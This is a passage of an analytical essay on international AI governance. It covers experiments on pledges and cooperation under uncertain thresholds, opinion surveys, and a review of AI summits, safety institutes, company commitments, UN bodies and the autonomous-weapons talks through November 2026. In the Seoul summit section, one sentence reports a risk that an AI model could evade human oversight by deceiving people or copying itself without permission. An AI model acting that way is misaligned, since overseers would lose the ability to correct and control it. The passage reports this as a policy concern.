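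A state that has decided to race still wants its rival to hold back, so it has a reason to promise restraint and then break its word, a difficulty the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. One reply is that a state which expects its rival to believe the promise has no reason to race, since it prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Talk can therefore help two governments that both want restraint and doubt each other, but it can't be used to identify a government that would rather race.

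### Groups that could talk

The theory assumes that people care only about their own payoffs and don't mind lying. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with a game about a shared resource. Students in groups of eight divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one. Like a fishery, the shared investment returned less per token as the group put more into it. Each student could gain by putting in more than was good for the group. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine a member, and some could do both. No outsider enforced their agreements.

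When students had plenty of tokens and could neither talk nor fine each other, they earned about 21 percent of the largest profit the resource could yield. This rose to 55 percent with one discussion and 73 percent with a discussion before every round. Fines without discussion raised it to 37 percent, but only 9 percent after subtracting the cost of fining. Groups that held one discussion and decided to let members fine each other did best, earning 93 percent, or 90 percent after costs.

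Talk alone worked better than fines alone, which is some evidence against the view that states respond only to pressure. The result for talk and fines together gives that view more support, but only a few groups had the option of adopting fines, and those that did so may have been more cooperative to begin with. Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on shared resources, later joined a team that had people harvest tokens on a computer screen. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that communication worked better than penalties in that experiment.

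Many other experiments have had similar results. In 1995, David Sally reviewed 35 years of them and estimated that letting people talk face to face raised cooperation by 40 percentage points or more. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet 2010) combined 45 results and found an average effect of about one standard deviation, which means that a typical person who could talk was more cooperative than roughly 84 percent of the people who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for conversation in person but only 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups.

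For comparison, *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a similar review of 187 results, puts the effect of rewards at 0.51 and that of punishments at 0.70. The games differed between the reviews, so these figures don't show that talk is twice as effective as payment. *Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), a much larger review, covers six decades of research and nine features of these games. Sanctions and communication raised cooperation the most, and people also cooperated more when their interests conflicted less.

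*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) separates three possible reasons why talking increases cooperation even when nobody can enforce promises. Talking might make people feel closer, let them judge how cooperative the other person is, or lead them to make promises that they dislike breaking. Conversation raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and judging the other person accounted for about 74 percent of the increase. Promises also contributed, but less.

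### A catastrophe at a known or unknown point

Negotiators on AI governance would be trying to avert a disaster rather than share out a fishery. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran an experiment on averting a disaster with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They designed it with climate change in mind but did not tell the students.

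The students played once, in groups of ten. Each had €11 to buy chips, which counted as contributions to a common effort. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost about €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge to buy a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals, which were also non-binding, and the pledges.

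Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. For others, a spinning wheel would set it somewhere between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips. In half of the groups, the size of the loss was also uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought per group | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
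| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

The prices explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone has pledged 15 chips. Keeping the pledge costs a student €6. Breaking it saves the €6 but forfeits 75 cents of shared benefit and brings on the €15 loss. Anyone who expects the others to keep their word therefore does better to keep theirs, which makes this an assurance game. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, puts it well: "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". (In the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, a single student had bought far less than promised.)

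If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the first 100 reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents of shared benefit, but pays €1 for the chip. The group as a whole gains €2. The group would therefore do best to buy all 200 chips, but each member would do better to leave the €1 chips to others, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

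Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others (about 166 chips on average, compared with 150) and pledged slightly more, but they bought about half as much. Several told the researchers they had proposed targets to get other people to contribute. These results are a reason to read ambitious declarations from AI summits with caution.

The experiment compares situations in which people had a reason to keep their pledges with situations in which they had none. It does not measure how much the pledges helped, because all the groups could exchange them.

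### Why an unknown threshold matters for AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, or how much computing power it would take to build such a system. The climbers on Yudkowsky and Soares's exploding ladder likewise don't know which rung will set off the explosion. A government that has promised to stop at a certain model size can tell itself that a slightly larger model is probably still safe. It would usually be right, and it would get most of the benefit while the whole world shared the risk.

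Warnings about how terrible a disaster would be don't solve this problem. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference in Magdeburg, because even the smallest possible loss was worth avoiding. The students who failed knew that missing the threshold would cost them a lot, but they had no point at which their own next chip would clearly matter.

Evidence about where the danger begins could therefore help more than further evidence about how bad it would be, at least with governments that already take the danger seriously. In a follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how uncertain the threshold was. Their theory predicts that cooperation succeeds when the uncertainty is below a certain level and fails when it is above it, and the participants' behaviour changed sharply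 around that level. At the prices in the first experiment, the level is a range of about 16 chips between the lowest and highest possible thresholds, but the students in that experiment faced a range of 100. Safety researchers could thus learn a great deal about which level of capability is dangerous, but cooperation would not become easier until they had narrowed the range enough.

Some governments doubt that there is a threshold at all. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this kind of doubt, but the same arithmetic suggests its effect. With a known threshold of 150, keeping the pledge is worthwhile only if the expected loss from breaking it exceeds €5.25. A student who thought there was less than a 35 percent chance that the €15 loss was real would do better to break the pledge. So agreeing on an exact threshold would not help if one of the governments thought the danger was imaginary.

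One difference between AI and the game may make cooperation easier. Each student received only a tenth of the benefit from an extra chip, so free-riding was very tempting. If nearly all the dangerous research takes place in the United States and China, each gets a much larger share of the safety it produces and can't assume that other countries will make up for its carelessness. But one country that built an uncontrollable system could undo everyone else's restraint, while in the game nine careful students could sometimes make up for a careless one.

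Barrett and Dannenberg think negotiators who face an unknown threshold should look for agreements that don't rely on fear of it. One option is to apply pressure through trade restrictions like those that protected the ozone layer. Another is a technical standard that becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. Their example is the MARPOL treaty, which used such standards to limit the oil that tankers release into the sea. A common format for AI incident reports might similarly spread without threats, since a country that uses it can read everyone else's reports. A cap on training runs would not, because a country gains more from exceeding the cap when others respect it.

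### Messages about the race

Framing might change what people want, whereas promises concern what people do once they know what they want. Critics of the race narrative expect citizens to favour racing if they hear AI described as a contest, and to favour cooperation if they hear about the shared danger.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this on 2,000 Americans in a survey published in 2019 for GovAI, a research group then based at the University of Oxford. Everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A quarter read only this, and the rest also read one of three messages: that America must stay ahead of China, that the race could cause a catastrophic war, or that AI endangers all of humanity. All respondents then said whether they wanted more investment in military AI and whether they wanted to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race,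 even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

The messages had little effect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports one clear effect, that the warning about war reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". In the raw results in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, the share who agreed fell only from 49 to 46 percent. Support for cooperation was 49 percent among people who read no extra message and 50 percent among those who read the warning. The message about staying ahead of China had no significant effect on either question.

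Even the one effect is uncertain. The warning about war and the message about humanity opened with the same paragraph about accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons. The warning then quoted Elon Musk, while the message about humanity quoted Stephen Hawking, and only the warning measurably changed opinions. With three messages and two questions, one such result could easily be due to chance.

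The experiment is also a weak test of the race narrative because even the people who read no extra message had already read that an arms race was under way. The message was also only a paragraph long, which can't reproduce years of speeches and headlines. The experiment with Chinese and American videos moved opinion much further.

Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans' support for more military AI was almost unrelated to their support for cooperation with China. Many people wanted both and did not see them as alternatives. GovAI suggests that future messages should explain how military investment makes cooperation less likely.

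Recent poll results also depend on whether the question makes people choose between AI leadership and safety. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance. In June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that when voters had to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These results are consistent, because people can value winning and still value safety more.

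For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute tried to make survey answers harder to manipulate. It showed 1,007 likely American voters pairs of policies, most with the strongest objection to each policy, and worded several questions in more than one way. Mandatory safety standards won every time they were an option. The institute campaigns for such standards, so it had an interest in the result, but its method is better than simply asking people whether they favor safety.

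### What people want from AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

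Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win. Government control and international rules also helped, but about a quarter as much. People favoured international rules most clearly for military AI.

The results from the two leading AI powers are less encouraging for a treaty. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Americans strongly favoured safety over innovation, whereas the Chinese preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. The public in both countries therefore seems more open to careful domestic rules than to sharing authority over AI with other countries.

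Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI was risky and unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. This does not show that warning people about AI would make them want safer rules, because they did not randomly assign anyone's fears, and people who worry about AI may differ in other ways. The same caution applies to Li (2026), who found in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* that people who considered AI beneficial and supported international cooperation had more trust in many of the organisations and countries involved in governing it, including rivals. Li suggests that stories about shared benefits might help to build trust, but trusting people may simply find such stories easier to believe.

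### Foreign criticism

The evidence is stronger on what happens when a country breaks an international promise and other countries criticise it. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz studied the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own emissions targets and face no penalty for missing them. AI declarations work in much the same way.

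In the main experiment, 2,884 Americans read about a future in which the United States had pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent. Its government then either did nothing, passed laws that would cut emissions by 5 percent, or passed laws that would meet the pledge. Half the participants also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

Foreign criticism lowered approval most when the government had kept only a small part of its promise. Approval of the 5 percent cut fell from 64 to 42 percent. Criticism made little difference when the government had kept the whole promise, and none when it had done nothing, because only 17 percent approved anyway. Without criticism, keeping the whole promise rather than a small part of it raised approval by only 9 percentage points. If foreigners criticised the government only when it fell short, the gain was about 30 points.

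The equivalent for AI would be a government that promised to test every powerful model but tested only a few. Many citizens would give it credit for doing something, unless they heard other governments say that it had broken its word. Criticism would achieve less against a government that openly refused to test anything.

In a further experiment, Tingley and Tomz found that a criticised government defended itself best by admitting that its critics were right and promising to do more. This reduced the damage to its approval from 22 points to 8, while telling other countries not to meddle reduced it only to 16. Such an apology does not bind the government to act, and the researchers do not know how often the public would accept one.

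Criticism from allies and from other countries had similar effects, which is mildly encouraging if China and the United States would have to criticise each other. However, the experiment did not name China, and "countries that were not US allies" is a much less provocative description. Democrats responded more strongly than Republicans, although approval of the 5 percent cut fell in both parties.

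An earlier experiment suggests that joining even a voluntary agreement can change domestic politics. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, reports that Americans were much more willing to support emissions controls in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement. If the same is true of AI policy, a president who signs a vague declaration makes it somewhat easier for supporters of AI legislation to win the argument at home.

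### Giving research to officials

Voters seldom decide technical policy, so evidence about officials is more useful. The best trials took place in Brazil, where mayors have considerable freedom over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 municipalities.

In one experiment, mayors and other officials could learn the results of studies that had measured a policy's effects. They were willing to pay for this information and changed their beliefs when they received it. They gave more weight to larger studies and, on average, did not care whether the research came from a rich or a poor country. In a second experiment, researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. These mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

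This is persuasion in the strict sense, because no one threatened the mayors or paid them to adopt the policy, and adopting it brought them little prestige. An effect of 10 points is respectable for an argument made in a short meeting. But reminder letters are cheap, they bring in money, and no town loses if its neighbour sends them too. The trial supports the hope that a government will adopt a useful safety test after foreign scientists show that it works, but gives much less support to the hope that it will give up a powerful model for the same reason.

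### Applying the results to rival governments

We can learn little about governments from the size of these effects. A student in Magdeburg could lose a few euros, and the researchers had set aside €20 per student to cover any losses. The differences between situations are more likely to apply to governments, because they depend on incentives that governments also have. If people stop keeping promises once the threshold becomes uncertain, governments with much more to gain from cheating have no obvious reason to behave better.

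Large stakes alone do not make cooperation harder, since multiplying every payoff in a game by a million leaves the best choice the same. But as the stakes rise, officials who expect to control AI may see the gains from winning a race as growing faster than the losses from a disaster, and Jin and colleagues' review suggests that cooperation declines as interests diverge. Governments may also fear domination by a rival, a fear that experiments with students cannot reproduce.

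Secrecy is a more serious difference. Ostrom's students saw how much their group had taken from the common resource, so they knew when someone had cheated and could complain at the next discussion. Tingley and Tomz likewise told their participants exactly what the government had promised and done. But a government may not learn about a rival's secret training run for months, if ever. Foreigners can't shame a government for an omission they don't know about, which is one reason to put disclosure before more ambitious commitments.

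Public disapproval also works differently in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. An American president has to care about approval to some extent, though few people choose a president because of AI rules. China's leaders do not face competitive elections and can restrict news of foreign criticism. As with the nuclear experiments, approval in a survey is easier to change than a vote, let alone a policy.

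Officials may not share the public's priorities either. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Ministers usually come from that group, though these respondents were not ministers themselves. A campaign that tests its messages on the general public could therefore overestimate how well they will persuade ministers.

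The finding that talking in person helps people cooperate is the most promising one for diplomacy, but also the hardest to apply there. If He and colleagues are right, talk helps mainly by letting people judge whether the other person is cooperative. An American president might judge a Chinese leader correctly and still learn little about China's army, its companies or its next leader. The president will also leave office within a few years, and the successor will not have taken part in the conversation. Ostrom's groups did better when they talked before every round than when they talked once, which supports holding regular meetings between officials who stay in their posts longer than presidents do.

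## What voluntary AI agreements between states have achieved

Governments have met regularly to discuss AI since 2023 and have issued many declarations. Signing was voluntary, so the declarations show fairly directly what states will promise without threats or payment. A signature is weak evidence that an agreement changed a government's behavior, because the government may be promising only what it already does. Stronger evidence would be a government later doing something it probably wouldn't have done without the agreement.

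The United States and China have rarely joined the same agreements:

| Agreement | United States | China | What signatories promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action on military AI, February 2023 | Joined | Joined | Words |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Led it | Stayed out | Words about conduct at home |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joined | Joined | Words |
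| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Joined | Stayed out | Words, and a plan to propose risk thresholds |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Joined | Stayed out | Words |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Stayed out | Joined | Words |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | Stayed out | Stayed out | Words |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Joined | Joined | Words |
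| Paris Call, November 2026 | Stayed out | Stayed out | Some disclosure |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Accepted | Accepted | To draft a text |

Both governments accepted four of these ten agreements, and none of the four requires either government to reveal or give up anything. This fits Barrett's expectation that a voluntary agreement will attract few members or require little of them. Even so, a few of these undemanding agreements had consequences.

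### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, over the objections of some British politicians. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They resolved to study the risks together and to write their own policies, which could differ by country. They also encouraged developers to explain how they would measure dangerous capabilities, but no government promised to test a model, report an accident or stop a project.

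Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reports that Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science, used the summit's opening session to call for AI to remain under human control. Xi Jinping's AI initiative had contained the same demand two weeks earlier, so the summit probably didn't change China's position, but it did get China to endorse a warning about AI catastrophe alongside the United States.

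The summit's most useful results came outside the declaration. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government listed the world's first AI Safety Institute, the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and its work to get leading companies to publish their safety policies. Four major developers also agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

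Governments came closest to discussing real limits at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. In a statement included in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative described two severe risks. A model might give terrorists or other non-state groups real help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, such as by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to develop proposals before the next summit.

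The press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government, 2024) calls the Seoul statement the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. Shared thresholds were a sensible aim, since the students in Magdeburg mostly kept their pledges only when they knew where the danger began. But the next summit didn't produce any. China took part in the discussions in Seoul, but Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* confirms that it did not join the statement.

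France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The statement set no limits on AI, so signing it would have placed no burden on either country.

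At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries signed a declaration, this time including both the United States and China. It was mainly about access to AI, economic growth and social benefits. It described its initiatives as voluntary and gave severe risks much less attention than the Seoul ministers had.

The number of signatories rose while the safety content shrank. This does not look like a norm becoming established, because in Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle latecomers adopt the same norm that the pioneers promoted. The summits depended heavily on who held office in a few capitals, and the norm lost some of its most important sponsors before it had spread far. Britain's government changed in July 2024 and America's in January 2025, and the later hosts had other priorities.

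### The safety institutes

The AI safety institutes have lasted better than the summit agenda. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists three functions for the British institute: testing advanced AI systems, carrying out safety research, and helping governments and others exchange information. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up theirs over the following year or so. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared that they aimed to build a network of these institutes. The network, which does not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

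The Bletchley summit was only partly responsible for the first two institutes. Britain's grew out of a taskforce the government had set up months earlier, and the American one followed from an executive order on AI that Joe Biden signed the same week as the summit. Both governments were already worried about advanced AI. The later institutes are better evidence of influence. Several governments without a leading AI company soon created similar bodies, most of them with almost the same name, and nobody had threatened or paid them. They may have been persuaded, or they may just have wanted to join the network, which would be social influence rather than persuasion.

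Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and also tasked the center with opposing burdensome foreign rules. The international network dropped "safety" from its name later that year.

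The institutes continued testing models. The American institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The administration disliked the word "safety" but had extended pre-release testing to more companies. This is some of the best evidence that a practice from the Bletchley period had become established, because it continued after the officials who championed it had left.

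The practice is mostly domestic, however, and a company that lets its own government test a model doesn't thereby share anything with foreign governments. Allies have sometimes worked together. In late 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested a model from Anthropic and another from OpenAI and published their findings. But China has no part in such arrangements, and American testing may become more secretive. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether this scheme will connect to CAISI's testing at all.

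### The Seoul pledges and their Chinese counterpart

At the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea also obtained promises from companies. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described the aim as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", though the companies choose their own thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024).

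Many companies did what they had promised. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one before Seoul. Some of the others might have written one anyway, but the deadline set in Seoul probably hurried them.

The idea then spread to China. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu.ai signed. Seven months later, in December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares the two. They share some identical wording, and in both, companies promise to have testers attack their models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to organise themselves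 to keep advanced systems secure.

There is no sign that any foreign government threatened or paid these companies. It is harder to tell whether they were imitating Seoul or responding to the Chinese government, and there is good evidence for both.

The Chinese government was closely involved. A think tank under the industry ministry announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. The alliance had been active on safety before any foreign summit. Concordia AI reports that the alliance announced a committee on AI safety and security in September 2023 and a project on aligning AI with human values that October. Its earlier work also gave companies a practical reason to sign. In 2019 and 2020, its working groups produced recommendations and a voluntary pledge that, according to Singer, became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms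 and deepfakes. A company that expects regulation to follow a pledge may want to be on good terms with the people drafting it. Companies may therefore have felt domestic pressure to sign, although there was no foreign pressure.

Domestic motives explain why Chinese companies made a pledge in 2024, but not why it resembled the one from Seoul. Concordia AI observed in late 2023 that Chinese companies preferred general statements about ethics, while leading American companies had made specific commitments on matters such as testing. A year later the Chinese companies had a specific list too, with some of the same wording. The simplest explanation is that Chinese officials and companies wanted a safety pledge for their own reasons and borrowed much of its content from abroad.

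The Chinese commitments borrowed the Seoul commitments' promises of disclosure but weakened the part that could lead to costly limits. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines for severe risks and what a company will do if a model crosses them. The Chinese commitments put less weight on red lines and contain more about protecting data, critical infrastructure and open-source projects. Singer suggests that the government wanted AI to strengthen the economy, and that red lines might have looked like a return to its recent crackdown on technology companies.

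This looks most like what Johnston calls mimicking, but it is still useful. Singer notes that in China a governance idea lasts longer if people can trace it to Chinese roots, so the government often launches a domestic version before it joins an international one. Foreigners who want China to adopt a safety practice may do better to let Chinese institutions rewrite and rename it than to ask for signatures on a Western text.

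### Company reports to the G7

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, runs the most regular disclosure scheme. Under Japan's chairmanship in 2023, it began the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting system based on the code. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations submitted reports in the first round.

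For the first time, outsiders could compare companies' accounts of their own practices. But nobody checks the answers, and a company can leave out whatever would embarrass it. The governments reveal nothing about themselves, and their leaders seem to be losing interest. Tanner and colleagues report that the G7 updated the scheme in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in the texts they agreed on in Évian the following month. Their firmest AI commitments there were about protecting children online, although they also discussed sharing information about incidents. The scheme could survive without leaders' attention, as routine schemes often do, if companies keep reporting.

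### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The United Nations includes more countries than the summits or the G7. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping countries develop AI. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, note that each country supported the other's resolution. Neither country had to change its conduct as a result. That September, UN members also agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue.

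The panel has 40 members from all UN regions, and Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. When the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. In its first report, presented in July, the panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. It also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The chairs made no recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence.

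The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva the same month. It was the first international forum on AI to give all 193 member states a seat. The United States took part at a fairly low level, sending a White House adviser who spoke mainly about adoption and growth. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some specialists saw the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The panel's mandate lasts three years, but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

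No government is known to have changed its policy because of the panel or the Dialogue, though it is too early to expect much. The panel probably has more potential to influence policy. Its findings overlap with those of the International AI Safety Report, but many governments that had no say in that report helped create the panel. A Kenyan or Indonesian official who wants to argue for AI testing can now cite a UN source. That source carries less weight in the United States, which voted against the panel's appointment.

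Two initiatives in November 2026 showed impatience with this pace and how hard it is to increase. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts would be real disclosure if the signatories send them. The Paris Call is more substantive than the New Delhi Declaration, but it has less than a tenth as many members, and neither the United States nor China signed it. It also sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

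Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres has no power to make governments agree, and no state has made a commitment in response. The Seoul company pledges suggest that a deadline can still be useful, but the companies had accepted that deadline themselves.

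### Declarations on military AI

Governments have been more cautious about agreeing to limits on their own armed forces, because restraint could make them lose a war. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to use the technology responsibly. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint that included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did not endorse the blueprint, but two months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control those decisions.

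Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, as the principles became somewhat more concrete. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, whose principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The United States and China both declined to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

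The United States promoted a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed since 2023, though China and Russia have not. The endorsing countries pledge to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. An army that did all of this would be noticeably more careful, but the declaration does not require countries to show one another that they are following it.

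The declaration mostly described what the Pentagon already required. The Pentagon had updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a month before the United States announced the declaration's first version. The declaration may have had more effect on smaller armed forces that had no such policy, though this is hard for outsiders to confirm. American policy also remains easy to change. Tanner and colleagues report that Trump ordered another update to the directive in June 2026, which he could do without consulting the other countries.

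### What the Geneva conference decided

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have come closest to a legal limit on military AI. These weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, have discussed them for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

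A large majority of countries wanted to move from discussion to negotiation. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for talks on an agreement, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had already proposed that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol would be legally binding on the states that joined it.

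The members' review conference began in Geneva on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Around two in the morning, they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

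The UN arms conference's 128 member states gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus. They did not authorise treaty negotiations, and they put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

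People disagreed about how to describe the outcome. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Jerusalem Post's headline, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, is similarly hopeful, but Deen's (2026) *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* is not. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ministry has a point, because the members have agreed to a timetable for producing a text. But the United States and Russia can each still prevent the text from becoming binding, or from being finished at all.

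The conference also offers discouraging evidence about persuasion. The majority made nearly all the concessions because Russia had a veto. Social influence failed too. Fear of standing alone may have led China to sign the nuclear test ban, but being outvoted 163 to 5 did not change the position of the United States or Russia. Russia was fighting a war in which drones were central, and that probably mattered more to it than its reputation in Geneva.

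Løvold concludes that states serious about autonomous weapons will have to pursue the issue elsewhere, as Canada did with landmines. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding agreement, and these states could write a treaty without the others. Their treaty might influence countries that stayed out, as the landmine ban did. But many governments expect autonomous weapons to matter more in war than landmines did, so countries outside a ban would have stronger reasons to ignore it.

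### Whether the agreements are empty

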